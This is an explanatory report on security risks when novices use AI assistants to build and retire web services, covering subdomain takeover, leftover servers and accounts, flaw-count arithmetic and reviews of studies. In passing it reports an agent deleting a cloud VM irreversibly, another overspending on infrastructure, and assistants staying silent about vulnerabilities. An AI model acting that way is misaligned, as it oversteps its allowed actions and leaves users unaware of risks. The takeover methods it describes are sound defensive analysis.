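The wait between deleting the DNS record and deleting the site matters because other computers may keep a copy of the record for up to an hour. If the volunteer deletes the site after only five minutes, a stranger who immediately claims its name can receive its visitors for up to 55 minutes.

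If the site is already gone, the volunteer should delete the record straight away, unless the clinic's other pages still load something from the old address, such as a logo or a script. In that case, *DANGLEGEDDON* (2026), a report by Silent Push, a company that sells DNS record monitoring, advises reclaiming the freed name first, then removing the reference and the record.

Certificate alerts can help catch takeovers that prevention missed. Issuers list new certificates in public logs, and free or cheap services will email a domain's owner when one appears for any of its subdomains. Frieß and colleagues estimate that this reveals a takeover within a few hours, provided that the attacker requests a certificate. Silent Push recommends CAA records, which state which issuers may provide certificates for a domain. Frieß and colleagues consider these less useful because an attacker can apply to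 a permitted issuer, and only 2% of the parent domains in their data had such a record.

### How a provider can prevent a takeover

Some providers make customers prove that they own a domain before they can connect it to a hosted site. The provider issues a random code, and the customer publishes it in a TXT record, a DNS entry that holds plain text. Only someone with access to the clinic's domain account can do this, so the stranger could create a site on the same platform but could not attach trial.clinic.example to it. On Microsoft's Azure, the record's name begins with `asuid`. Silent Push found 4,925 dangling records that it could not claim, which it attributes to this kind of safeguard.

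Providers can easily get the ownership check wrong. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested it at 20 leading vendors for *HostingChecker*, a system that searches for names open to takeover (*Detecting and Measuring Security Risks of Hosting-Based Dangling Domains*, 2023). They opened two accounts at each vendor, connected a domain from the first, shut the service down, and tried to claim the domain from the second. All 20 vendors had at least one weakness. Cloudflare, for instance, asked for a TXT record but also accepted any domain that already pointed to Cloudflare, so a dangling record passed the check. *Detecting and Measuring Security Implications of Entangled Domain Verification in CDN* (2024) repeated the two-account test on content delivery networks, which serve copies of a site from many locations, and found that some allowed takeovers. Several vendors changed their checks after Zhang and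 colleagues reported the flaws, so the 2023 paper's results, from 2021 and 2022, may overstate the problem today.

Proof of ownership doesn't help on Elastic Beanstalk because the stranger's server answers any request that reaches it, whatever name the visitor typed. A provider can instead make freed names impossible to claim by adding random characters to each name or refusing to reissue used names. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 47 services added random characters and 12 never reissued a name, but 70 let customers choose any free name, including one that another customer had given up.

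In March 2026, AWS introduced storage bucket names that belong to a single account. However, the old shared naming is still the default, AWS can't convert existing buckets, and Terraform files have to specify the new kind. An assistant trained on older files will probably leave that setting out.

### Counting the records and the takeovers

Liu, Hao and Wang (2016), in *All Your DNS Records Point to Us*, made the first large count of dangling DNS records. They collected the subdomains of the 10,000 most popular websites and of about 4,400 American university and government domains, along with a million main domains. They looked for records pointing to three things a stranger could claim: released cloud addresses, abandoned accounts at nine popular services, and expired domains. They found 467 exploitable records in 277 of the popular domains and 52 university ones. Across all their data, they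 confirmed 791 dangling records and listed 5,982 more as possible, mostly because they could not test every cloud address.

A later study, *Cloud Strife* (Borgolte, 2018), examined those addresses. When a customer gives up a server at AWS or Azure, the server's numeric address returns to a shared pool, and the next customer may get it. The team requested addresses 14 million times and received 1.6 million different ones, each about nine times on average, so an attacker could keep requesting addresses until a particular one came up. Of 130 million domains, more than 700,000 pointed to an available address.

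The 700,000 figure depends on how well the team could tell a free address from one that was in use but not responding. They tried pings, which check whether a machine replies, and requests to 36 common ports. Frieß and colleagues later tested cloud-hosted names and found that 72% answered a ping while 89% returned a web page, so pings alone would have missed many working sites. The port requests should have caught most of those, but nobody has recalculated the figure.

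Zhang and colleagues studied only takeovers through hosting services, not address-based ones. They took 11.4 million subdomains, nearly all belonging to the million most popular sites, from the logs of a large Chinese DNS provider and checked them 101 times between December 2021 and July 2022. Of the 114,063 names on services that allowed takeovers, 10,351 (9.1%) became vulnerable. The researchers rechecked a sample of about 5,200 and confirmed 95%. About 270 new vulnerable names appeared each week, and 36.3% stayed vulnerable for more than a month. A single storage service run by the Chinese company Baidu accounted for 1,250 of the vulnerable names.

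Unlike these three studies, which counted opportunities for takeover, Frieß and colleagues counted actual takeovers. From 2020 to 2023 they monitored names that pointed to 12 cloud platforms, mostly separate services of Azure and AWS, starting with 1.5 million names and ending with 3.1 million. Every week they downloaded each site's front page and its sitemap, the file that lists its pages. When unrelated sites changed in the same way at about the same time, they inspected the new content by hand and wrote a signature to find more cases. They found 20,904 hijacks on 17,698 names, which is about 0.6% of the names they monitored by the end. More than a third of the hijacks lasted over 65 days.

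None of the 20,904 hijacks involved a released IP address, although the researchers also monitored names with A records. In every case, the attacker re-registered a name that the previous customer had chosen freely, as the stranger did with `clinic-trial`. Re-registering a name takes one attempt, while getting a particular IP address takes many. None of the hijacked names were on Google's cloud, which assigns part of each name at random.

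This is good evidence about mass abuse but weaker evidence about targeted attacks. The signatures depended on the same content appearing on many sites, so they would probably have missed an attacker who took over one address and put up a careful copy of one clinic's login page.

The newest count comes from Silent Push, which has a commercial interest in reporting many dangling records. It found 85,254 of them across 12,527 domains of government bodies and large companies that allow outside security testing, and about 16,500 seemed worth a closer look. The company automated the takeover of about 4,000 subdomains. Another 7,000 needed further checks, and provider safeguards protected about 5,000 of those. Silent Push used the model Claude Opus 5 to write its scripts and had a working mass-takeover program within hours. If attackers can do the same, a small clinic has less reason to assume it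 is too obscure to be a target.

The most recent academic work, *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues, 2026), looked for certificates and other credentials that stay valid after an owner loses a whole domain. For newly created domains, 2.7% of certificates outlived the ownership they were based on, and issuers revoked only 4.3% of those. The pattern suggested abuse by people who register domains briefly more than forgetfulness by owners, so the 2.7% is not an estimate of how common mistakes like the clinic's are.

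### Why the counts don't describe novices

Except for Borgolte's study of 130 million domains, these studies began with lists of popular websites, universities, governments or Fortune 500 companies. Large organizations have many more names to lose track of. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the 1,000 most popular sites averaged 455 subdomains each, while the clinic has perhaps three. Attackers also seem to prefer established names. Frieß and colleagues found that 98.5% of the hijacked main domains were more than a year old, and most were over ten years old. By that standard, a novice's brand-new domain is a poor target, but a clinic that has had its domain since 2010 is a good one, even if its booking site is new.

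Nobody has published a count of dangling records that separates services built with AI assistants from others, or novices' services from professionals'. Axios reported 380,000 public assets on AI building platforms, but a search for working sites can't find records whose sites have gone. For a first estimate, a researcher could note which of the 984 live applications in the audit by Deng and colleagues use their owners' domains, then check those again a year later.

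### Whether assistants leave more records behind

Assistants could make dangling records more or less common. With an assistant, a trial site takes almost no effort to create. If the volunteer tries three designs and gives each its own subdomain, the clinic has three records to remember instead of one. An agent that starts a new session in June may not know about the record from March. Even if it does, it often has access only to the cloud account, because the volunteer added the record by hand at the domain company. The volunteer can see both accounts but doesn't know that they are connected.

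The volunteer could make the problem worse by adding a single wildcard record, `*.clinic.example`, instead of a record for every trial. The wildcard sends every unused subdomain to the hosting platform. If the platform has weak ownership checks, a stranger can then claim any of those subdomains, such as `payments.clinic.example`, as *Can I Take Your Subdomain?* (2020) explains. Zhang and colleagues found at least 191 wildcard domains that pointed to exploitable services.

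On the other hand, an agent that uses infrastructure as code can avoid the mistake almost entirely. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, describe several ways for an agent to manage a cloud account, including typed commands, the provider's web pages, and infrastructure as code. With the last of these, one file can hold both the trial site and its record:

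```
resource "aws_elastic_beanstalk_environment" "trial" {
  name         = "clinic-trial"
  application  = aws_elastic_beanstalk_application.booking.name
  cname_prefix = "clinic-trial"
}

resource "aws_route53_record" "trial" {
  zone_id = aws_route53_zone.clinic.zone_id
  name    = "trial.clinic.example"
  type    = "CNAME"
  ttl     = 60
  records = [aws_elastic_beanstalk_environment.trial.cname]
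}
```

(A complete file would also declare the application, the software it runs on and the clinic's DNS zone.)

The last line of the record refers to the site, so Terraform treats the record as dependent on the site. It creates the site before the record, and when the volunteer asks the agent to remove the trial, `terraform destroy` deletes the record before the site. Terraform doesn't wait for the TTL to pass before deleting the site, but the TTL is only 60 seconds, so the gap is short.

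This works only if the clinic manages its DNS through a service that Terraform can reach. The volunteer also has to avoid deleting the site on the provider's web page, since that leaves the DNS record behind as before. And somebody has to keep Terraform's state file, which lists what Terraform has created. If the agent worked in a temporary environment that has since disappeared along with the state file, `terraform destroy` finds nothing to remove.

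Platforms that host everything themselves also avoid the problem. If the trial only ever had an address under the platform's domain, the clinic never created a record that could dangle. This protection ends when the owner connects their own domain. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 44 of the 60 website-building services allowed takeovers, more than in any other category. Unbounce accounted for 212 vulnerable names, but the other leading builders accounted for only a few dozen each.

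The risk of dangling records probably depends on where novices host their sites. Those who use an address supplied by their hosting platform should leave almost no dangling records. Those who buy a domain and let an agent create sites in a cloud account have most of the risk factors. There are no figures on how many people are in each group.

### Servers, backups and accounts that nobody uses

A forgotten server at least shows up on the bill, though perhaps not soon enough. Wiggers, in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, describes an agent that rented $6,531 worth of oversized infrastructure within 24 hours in May 2026, and notes that cloud bills run about a day behind. A trial server that costs a few dollars a month is easier to overlook. It gets no updates. If the agent copied the real appointments onto it for a realistic test, it holds the same data as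 the live site with less protection.

Backups are even cheaper and last longer. The clinic's nightly copies go to the bucket `clinic-backups`, and closing the booking site doesn't delete them. By default, Terraform won't delete a bucket that still contains files. This protects against accidental deletion, but `terraform destroy` can fail and leave years of patient records in place. Deleting a bucket also requires care if other programs still use it. Global IP Action (2025) describes an experiment in which abandoned buckets received more than 8 million requests, including some for software packages. Anyone who took over those names could have sent back malicious files.

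Unused accounts are the hardest to notice because they cost nothing and don't appear in any infrastructure file. The clinic might have a test login from the first demonstration, the account of a volunteer who left in the spring, and an email-service account that still accepts its old key. A thief who gets into any of them has the same access its owner had. If the departed volunteer also registered clinic.example with a personal card, the domain will lapse when the card expires. Whoever registers the domain next can then receive the clinic's email, including password resets for every account opened with a clinic address.

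An agent can help clear all this away, but asking it to "delete everything we don't use" is risky. In tests on Azure for *TheMCPCompany* (2025), GPT-5 deleted a virtual machine by mistake and could not undo the deletion. Newer models may be more careful, but it would still be safer for the volunteer to ask for a list first and check it with the receptionist, who may know that somebody still uses the old server every Friday.

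## Judging whether AI help raises the rate

The clinic's site can pick up a flaw when the assistant writes the firewall rules, when it repairs an error, or when the volunteer deletes a trial copy. That doesn't show that the clinic would have been safer without the assistant. The effect of AI help on security depends on three quantities that are easy to confuse: how many flaws an average service has, how many services there are, and how long each flaw stays open. AI help could lower one while raising another.

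### Flaws per service, number of services and time open

Take an invented case. Before AI assistants, novices launch 10 services a month, each with 6 flaws. Nobody fixes anything, so a flaw disappears only when its owner shuts the service down, which happens after 10 months on average. Each month adds 60 flaws, and about ten months' worth of them are open at any time, so the stock is 600. In general, once the numbers have settled:

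stock = new flaws per month × average months open

This is Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues. The formula depends only on the average time a flaw stays open, so it also works if some flaws close within a day and others stay open for years.

Then assistants arrive, and novices launch 70 services a month with only 4 flaws each:

| | Without assistants | With assistants |
|---|---|---|
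| Services launched per month | 10 | 70 |
| Flaws per service | 6 | 4 |
| New flaws per month | 60 | 280 |
| Average months open | 10 | 10 |
| Services online | 100 | 700 |
| Open flaws | 600 | 2,800 |

The number of flaws per service has fallen by a third while the total has more than quadrupled, so an advertisement praising safer services and a headline about a surge in new flaws could both be accurate. To bring the stock of open flaws back down to 600, owners would have to close them after about two months instead of ten (600 ÷ 280 new flaws a month ≈ 2.1 months). If owners never closed flaws, the stock would reach 6,720 after two years and keep growing.

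A patient deciding whether to trust a booking site cares about the flaws in that site, while a regulator or an attacker scanning the whole internet cares about the total across all sites. Cutting one site's flaws by a third can lower the patient's risk by less than a third, because an attacker may need only one flaw. If each flaw has a 30% chance of being found and used within a year, independently of the others, a site with 6 flaws has an 88% chance of a break-in in that year and a site with 4 has a 76% chance.

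The best evidence that the number of services is rising comes from the growth of platforms such as Lovable. Infrastructure code on GitHub shows a similar trend, with Barrak and colleagues counting 12,700 proposed changes in January 2025 and 35,400 in May 2026. Changes with traces of an AI agent rose from fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 to 8,057 in May 2026, roughly a third of the growth. Changes that an agent openly submitted also created new infrastructure more often than people's changes did (34.0% against 21.4%). None of this shows how many of the new services would have been built without AI help.

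### What the volunteer would have done instead

A claim that AI help raises the rate needs a baseline, and the clinic has at least five to choose from:

| Without an assistant, the volunteer might have | Likely flaws for the clinic to deal with |
|---|---|
| Built the site unaided | Many, if the site ever worked |
| Followed a tutorial | Whatever the tutorial left open |
| Hired an expert | Few at launch, but nobody to look after later changes |
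| Subscribed to a booking company's product | Mostly weak staff passwords and forgotten accounts |
| Kept the telephone and the paper diary | None online |

The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the clinic's AI-assisted site has 4 flaws, a site it built without AI would have had 6, and the booking company's product would have had 1. The assisted site then has 2 fewer flaws than the unaided one but 3 more than the product. Compared with keeping the paper diary, it adds 4 flaws, although the diary has its own risks and patients can't use it to book at night.

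People make many security mistakes without AI help, even when they know something about computers. *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (2022) describes two experiments with TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses. In one, people with knowledge of network security struggled to configure a web server correctly. In the other, participants used a standard command-line tool to create a certificate, and almost half wrongly believed they had made a valid one. Only 19% correctly checked the certificates they were given.

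The result of comparing AI help with tutorials depends on which tutorials are used. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2016 laboratory study of 54 Android developers in which those who used Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or books.

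Researchers have mostly studied the first two baselines, probably because those can be set up in a laboratory. Shaw's comparison of AI-written infrastructure files with public templates uses none of the five, because the volunteer would not have written those templates. Without Lovable, many of its non-technical users would probably have used a subscription product or had no service at all.

### Early experiments that disagreed

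Jost and colleagues summarize three of the first experiments on people who code with an assistant, which used OpenAI's Codex, a 2021 model, and early versions of GitHub Copilot. Sandoval and colleagues (2023) had 58 students write a shopping list program in C. Those with Codex produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than about 10% higher than those without, and the researchers concluded that the assistant brought no new security risk. Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 students and professionals several security tasks in three languages, and those with Codex wrote less secure code. Asare and colleagues (2024) gave 25 people two tasks in C. Copilot users wrote more secure code for the harder task, but the researchers found no effect on the easier one.

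These results need not contradict each other. The groups were small, and an assistant can help with one task and mislead on another. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, blame much of the disagreement on inconsistent methods. They propose giving people and models identical instructions, running their code in identical environments, and judging its security only after it passes a functional test. Existing comparisons often fall short of this. In one set of 72 tasks, for example, a single person wrote all the human solutions.

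Codex is several generations old, so even a clear result from 2023 would be weak evidence of what will happen when the clinic uses an assistant in December 2026.

### The 2026 Gemini study

Jost and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They recruited freelance developers through Upwork and assigned them to work without AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini, or with the paid version, which launched in 2024 as Gemini Advanced. Google has released several newer models since. Each developer had to build part of a Python web application in which users register, log in, and add or delete links to their other pages. The researchers told all participants to pay attention to security.

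Two researchers checked each working solution for five kinds of flaw and gave one point for each kind it avoided, so the score runs from 0 to 5. They scored 138 working solutions from the 159 developers in the final sample:

| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average security score | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Developers without security experience | 1.80 | 2.12 | 2.68 |
| Developers with security experience | 1.81 | 2.04 | 2.00 |

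No difference between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The gap between the paid version and no AI came closest (p = 0.065, above the usual 0.05 threshold). Gemini may still have had an effect too small for the study to detect. The researchers had planned for 159 scored solutions, enough to detect a medium-sized difference, and the gap of 0.45 points is smaller than that. The results are compatible with a modest benefit or none, and they make a large harm unlikely.

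The third column of the middle row matters most for novices. Developers without security experience scored 0.88 points higher with paid Gemini than without AI. But that comparison is between groups of 19 and 20 people, and it was not among the study's hypotheses. The published averages and variances imply a margin of error of roughly 0.8 points in either direction. These developers also aren't novices in this report's sense, since everyone in the study had been programming for at least a year.

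Gemini helped with some flaws much more than others:

| Share of working solutions with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| No protection against cross-site requests (CSRF) | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Inadequate checks on what users type | 83% | 90% | 78% |

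Password storage improved most, and several participants described asking Gemini which method to use. An assistant that answers questions well doesn't help much with risks that developers don't think to ask about. Hardly anyone in any group protected against cross-site request forgery, and only four developers mentioned trying.

### Experience and missing participants

Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini cannot replace programming experience. Their regression supports half of this conclusion, that more experienced developers do better. An increase in experience of one standard deviation, roughly five years, raised the odds of avoiding a given flaw by 23% (odds ratio 1.23, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.45). One passage of the paper gives the odds ratio as 1.43, but the regression table gives 1.23.

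In the same regression, paid Gemini had an odds ratio of 1.54 compared with no AI, about the same as for ten extra years of experience. The Gemini estimate is less certain than the one for experience, with an interval from 1.06 to 2.25 before correction for multiple comparisons. Still, it would be odd to conclude from these two estimates that experience helps and Gemini doesn't.

A more serious problem is who was left in the comparison. Jost and colleagues assigned 189 people to groups and then excluded 30 who had not followed the rules on AI. Seven in the group without AI had used it anyway, while 14 in the free group and 9 in the paid group had used no AI or the wrong one. The researchers then set aside solutions that did not work:

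| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 60 | 67 | 62 |
| Left after exclusions | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| Working solutions that were scored | 47 | 41 | 50 |

The average for free Gemini included only 61% of the people assigned to it, compared with about 80% in the other two groups. It excluded anyone who found free Gemini useless and switched to ChatGPT, and anyone whose program never ran. The people who remained may well have been more skilled or more content with the tool. Comparing everyone by assigned group would avoid this problem, but it would require a rule for scoring programs that don't work.

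### A study in which the number of working programs doubled

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional freelance developers each do two programming tasks in Java, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other, harder task was to let a program count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission. Participants knew that the researchers would judge both function and security.

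None of the solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot. In the connection task, 18 of the 22 developers with Copilot used an outdated encryption standard or left the choice open, compared with 19 of the 22 without. Copilot made a much larger difference to whether the program worked. In the Gmail task, 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot produced a working program, compared with 10 without, and the average time was 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 without.

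Copilot did not raise the rate of insecure solutions, which was already 100% without it. But with Copilot, the same number of developers produced twice as many working programs, all of them insecure. If all of these programs had gone online, Copilot would have doubled the number of insecure programs these developers put on the internet. This is the same effect as in the invented example above, on a small scale and with professionals. It might be stronger among novices, because many of them would never finish without help.

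*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) tested automation scripts of the kind a non-expert might request from three AI platforms, and every script contained vulnerabilities. Testing assistants on their own can't show that AI raises the rate, because every unaided developer in the Copilot study also wrote flawed code.

A safe default improved security more than the assistant did. Java's connection library checks a server's certificate against a list of trusted ones unless the programmer turns the check off, and 41 of the 44 developers left it on. The programmer has to add a separate check that the certificate belongs to the intended server, and none of the developers did, with or without Copilot.

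*The Vibe Shift in Software Engineering* (2026) suggests that security gets worse as people hand more of the work to AI. It compares traditional coding, coding with GitHub Copilot, and a simulation of vibe coding. The vibe coders finished 27% faster than the traditional group but had 22% more vulnerabilities, while the Copilot users had 10% more. These percentages are hard to interpret because the paper describes the vulnerabilities in traditional code only as "minimal," and a 22% increase on a very small number would add few vulnerabilities.

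### Whether AI help shortens the time

Experiments that end when the code is finished can't show how long its flaws would stay open, but they offer clues. A flaw stays open at least until its owner suspects it, and few developers in these studies suspected any. Jost and colleagues asked participants to rate the security of their own solutions. The average ratings out of 7 were 5.23 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini, although the average solution had about three of the five flaws. In the Copilot study, five developers without Copilot and two with it recognized that their Gmail program was insecure. In both studies, developers were confident with or without AI, and the differences between groups were too small to mean much.

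*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes three barriers that keep non-technical people from securing OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that runs on a person's own computer. They may not know about the risk, may know about it but not what to do, or may know what to do but lack the skill to do it. An assistant can help with the last two barriers by answering questions, but the first remains unless somebody raises the subject.

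A pilot experiment in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) gives some idea of what happens when an assistant raises it. The 41 participants, about half of them new to secure design, judged whether listed security threats were real. The two groups with advice from a language model correctly identified 8.1 and 9.4 threats on average, compared with 6.0 and 7.4 in the two groups without it. The groups with advice also accepted more false alarms. For the clinic, that would mean fewer missed flaws but more evenings spent on problems that don't exist, and the volunteer might stop reading the warnings.

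Repair is easier to test in a laboratory. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a study design in which each participant fixes two vulnerable programs by hand and two with a language model, with up to 30 minutes for each. Because everyone does both, differences in skill largely cancel out. The design measures how long a repair takes once someone has started. Most of the time that a novice's flaw exists probably passes before then, so even an assistant that halves repair time might barely reduce the number of unfixed flaws.

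### Comparing AI and human changes in real projects

Outside the laboratory, researchers and companies compare code that AI helped write with code that it apparently didn't. These comparisons cover a large amount of real work, but nobody assigned the developers to use AI, so the two groups can differ in many other ways.

CodeRabbit's *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report*, announced in December 2025, covers 470 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from open-source projects. AI helped write 320 of them, and people wrote the other 150 without AI. TechRadar's *AI-generated code contains more bugs and errors than human output* reports that the pull requests written with AI averaged 10.83 issues each, compared with 6.45 for the others, and had 1.57 times as many security issues.

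CodeRabbit sells an AI tool that reviews pull requests, so it benefits if people worry about AI-written code. A larger problem is that CodeRabbit counts issues per pull request, not per line. Among the infrastructure changes that Barrak and colleagues studied, the median change with hidden traces of an agent had 302 lines, and the median human change had 71. If the AI changes in CodeRabbit's sample were just twice as long as the human ones, the AI-to-human ratio of security issues would fall from 1.57 per pull request to about 0.8 per line. The count per pull request is still useful for planning review work, because a reviewer who has to read the whole change faces more issues, but it doesn't show that AI writes less secure code.

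The "human" group may not be purely human either. Barrak and colleagues searched every commit (a recorded step of the work) for signs of an AI agent, rather than relying on what each pull request declared. After excluding conventional automation, they found such signs in 12.3% of the pull requests that seemed to come from people. These hidden cases outnumbered the declared ones by 2.6 to 1. The search can't find code that a developer copied from a chat window. Such mislabeling usually makes the two groups look more alike than they are, so it could hide a real difference.

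The choice of projects can reverse a result. Overall, maintainers accepted 87.4% of pull requests with hidden agent traces and 78.9% of human ones. Within the same projects, they accepted the agents' changes 4.0 percentage points less often than people's. The overall figures favor agents because developers tend to use them in projects that accept most changes from anybody. A security comparison that pools many projects, as CodeRabbit's does, could mislead in the same way.

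Barrak and colleagues come closest to comparing security settings. They used two AI models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, to label more than 230,000 infrastructure changes, and checked samples by hand. About 14.2% of the changes with hidden agent traces widened permissions, compared with 9.8% of human changes and 9.5% of those that agents openly submitted. The differences could be due to chance and labeling errors. Wider permissions are not always a flaw, since a program that starts to save backups needs permission to save them.

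### Large counts without denominators

Apiiro, which sells application security software, examined thousands of code repositories from developers at Fortune 50 companies for *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (2025). According to IT Brew's *AI is fixing coding typos but creating timebombs* (2025), developers with AI help made three to four times as many commits as others but grouped them into fewer pull requests, and by June 2025 their AI-written code was producing 10,000 new security findings a month.

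The 10,000 findings would be easier to interpret alongside the amount of code. If the title's two multiples describe the same developers over the same period, findings per commit rose about 2.5 times. But commits vary widely in size, and the number of findings in AI-written code also rises as more developers use AI, even if the code gets no worse. Apiiro's warning about review is more convincing, since colleagues find it harder to check a few very large pull requests than many small ones. That problem doesn't affect the clinic because nobody there reviews changes.

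Counts of public vulnerability records have the same weakness. Researchers at Georgia Tech count the CVE entries that they link to AI-written code. If such a count rose from 20 a month to 60 while the amount of AI-written software in use grew fivefold, the rate would have fallen by 40%. The count also depends on whether the code carries traces of AI and on how hard people look for flaws, and both change over time.

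CVE counts also tend to miss flaws in what novices build, because the catalog mostly covers software that many people install or share. A flaw in one clinic's own booking site would not normally get an entry. The Lovable case, CVE-2025-48757, is a single entry, although Palmer found inadequate access rules behind 170 sites. The number of open databases could rise from 170 to 17,000 without adding to the count of AI-linked entries.

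### Non-specialists who set up systems

Most experiments so far are about programmers writing code. The clinic's volunteer isn't a programmer, and much of the risk is in configuration, such as firewall rules and DNS records. Two studies come closer to the volunteer's situation.

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024), who worked at Microsoft, tested its assistant for people who manage a company's user accounts and devices. They recruited 182 freelancers and gave half of them the assistant. Of the 181 whose results counted, 49 had at most one year of experience in both account and device management. Participants with the assistant scored 34.5% higher on a set of questions (6.97 against 5.18 out of 11) and took about 30% less time to reach the same accuracy. The gain in accuracy seemed larger for less experienced people, but that difference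 could be due to chance.

The participants could look at the settings but not change them, so the trial measured how well people understand a system someone else built. Most of the improvement came from open questions that required participants to gather facts from logs and policies. On four multiple-choice questions about what particular settings do to users and security, those with the assistant averaged 2.01 correct answers and those without it 1.80, which was not a reliable difference. For the clinic, judging what a setting does matters more than gathering facts.

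About 25% of the people without Microsoft's assistant used some other AI tool, which the rules allowed. The trial therefore compared Microsoft's assistant with the web and any other tools people chose, so its result probably understates the benefit over using no AI.

Participants did change settings in the other study, *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025). Fifteen people who were not security professionals set up a Windows computer with advice from a chatbot and no access to the internet. Their five tasks included choosing a password, configuring the firewall and encrypting the drive. The researchers made the chatbot by further training Meta's small Llama 3.2 model on security advice. For the last two tasks, they secretly switched to a version they had trained to give bad advice.

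Eight of the 15 participants followed all of the bad advice, and four followed some of it. One who said the chatbot could not be trusted to guide an average person still opened two firewall ports on its advice.

The results with the sound chatbot are closer to ordinary use. It advised participants to make sure the firewall was on and leave the rest alone. That is good advice, but some participants found it too short and asked for specific rules. The chatbot then gave examples with port numbers, and some participants entered them, which made the computer less safe. An unaided person would probably have left the firewall alone, since Windows turns it on by default. The harm came from the assistant making an unnecessary change easy.

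Lit and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they can't show whether the risky rules outweighed the good advice on passwords and encryption. Fifteen participants are also too few to estimate how often any of this happens, and Llama 3.2 is far weaker than current assistants. The most useful part of the study may be its method, which compared recordings of what participants did on the computer with the chatbot's advice and with what participants said they had done.

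Zheng and colleagues tested a guided security check for OpenClaw with ten non-technical people and measured their knowledge and attitudes before and after. People who know more may configure things better, but the test couldn't show this because it had no comparison group.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment has compared the results when novices put a real service online with and without an AI assistant. The studies above show fairly precisely what such an experiment would need.

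Researchers would recruit people like the clinic's volunteer, such as teachers, nurses and shop owners who have never run a server, and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would get a current coding agent, another would get web search and tutorials but no AI, and the third would get a subscription to a ready-made booking product, because many of them would otherwise buy one. All three groups would receive the same request that the volunteer typed, a domain name, a cloud account with some credit, and two weeks to work, and participants would be allowed to give up.

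The study would not mention security to participants, because nobody reminds a real volunteer about it, but participants in both 2026 studies knew that it mattered. Jost and colleagues hid the purpose of their study after a pilot participant quit on learning that the group would have no AI. A similar cover story would work here, with the real purpose explained at the end. The sites would hold invented patient data, and the researchers could shut them down at any moment.

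**Three measurements.** Each one corresponds to a quantity in the formula:

| Quantity | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Number of services | Share of each group whose site takes a booking from a stranger |
| Flaws per service | Flaws that two testers can exploit, without knowing which group built the site |
| Time open | Which flaws are still there after 3, 6 and 12 months |

The testers would need both the source code and the cloud account, since neither an outside scan nor a code audit finds everything. They should score without seeing one another's ratings, like the three engineers who reviewed a sample of Shaw's scenarios. Participants would log in through a recorded environment, as in the Windows study. The recordings would also show who in the group without AI had used it anyway. Lit and colleagues lost the recordings of three participants to technical faults and a power cut, so a second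 copy would be worth keeping.

Egli and Balebako's rule of judging only working code gives a fair measure of flaws per working service. But if only the most capable people in the unaided group finish, their sites will make tutorials look safer than they are. The researchers should therefore also report flaws per person assigned, counting zero for anyone who gave up. If 90 of 100 people with an agent each launch a site with 4 flaws, and 30 of 100 people without one each launch a site with 6, the assisted sites have fewer flaws each, but the assisted group has put 360 flaws online and the unaided group 180.

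Researchers need enough participants to detect a difference between the groups. Suppose the true averages are 6 and 4 flaws per site, and individual sites typically vary by about 4 flaws around their group's average. By the standard formula, the researchers need about 63 working sites in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 45% of the unaided participants finish, as in the harder Copilot task, that group needs about 140 people. Novices would probably finish less often than the professionals who did that task.

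*The Struggle is Real* (2018) criticizes laboratory studies of TLS setup because they end on the first day and miss maintenance, such as renewing certificates and reacting to new vulnerabilities. The later months matter at least as much as the first day for the clinic. After three months, the researchers could ask each participant to add staff accounts. After six, they could announce a flaw in a package that the site uses and time the response. At the end, they would ask each participant to shut down the site, then check whether a DNS record, a backup or an old login remains.

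The agent used on the first day will be a year old when the follow-up ends. The researchers could recruit a new group with each new generation of models and keep following the earlier groups, since their sites, like the clinic's, will still be running what the old model wrote.

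## What an assistant should flag, and when

The clinic's site will probably go online with some flaws, and the assistant may have noticed a few of them. The volunteer may not hear about them unless the assistant flags them. A flag is anything an assistant says or does to bring a security issue to the user's attention without being asked. It can be a sentence in the chat, a question, or a refusal to publish until something changes.

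### How often assistants warn

Early chatbots rarely warned users about security risks. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined real ChatGPT conversations, mostly with GPT-3.5. In 30 cases, the chatbot wrote Java code that turned stored data back into program objects without checking the data first. This can let an attacker take over the program, but the chatbot didn't mention the risk in any of those cases.

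*Do LLMs Consider Security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2024, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, on 300 Stack Overflow questions in which programmers had posted vulnerable code while asking about something else. One programmer, whose code switched off the check that a website is genuine, asked why stray characters appeared in a file. All three models explained the stray characters, but none mentioned the disabled check.

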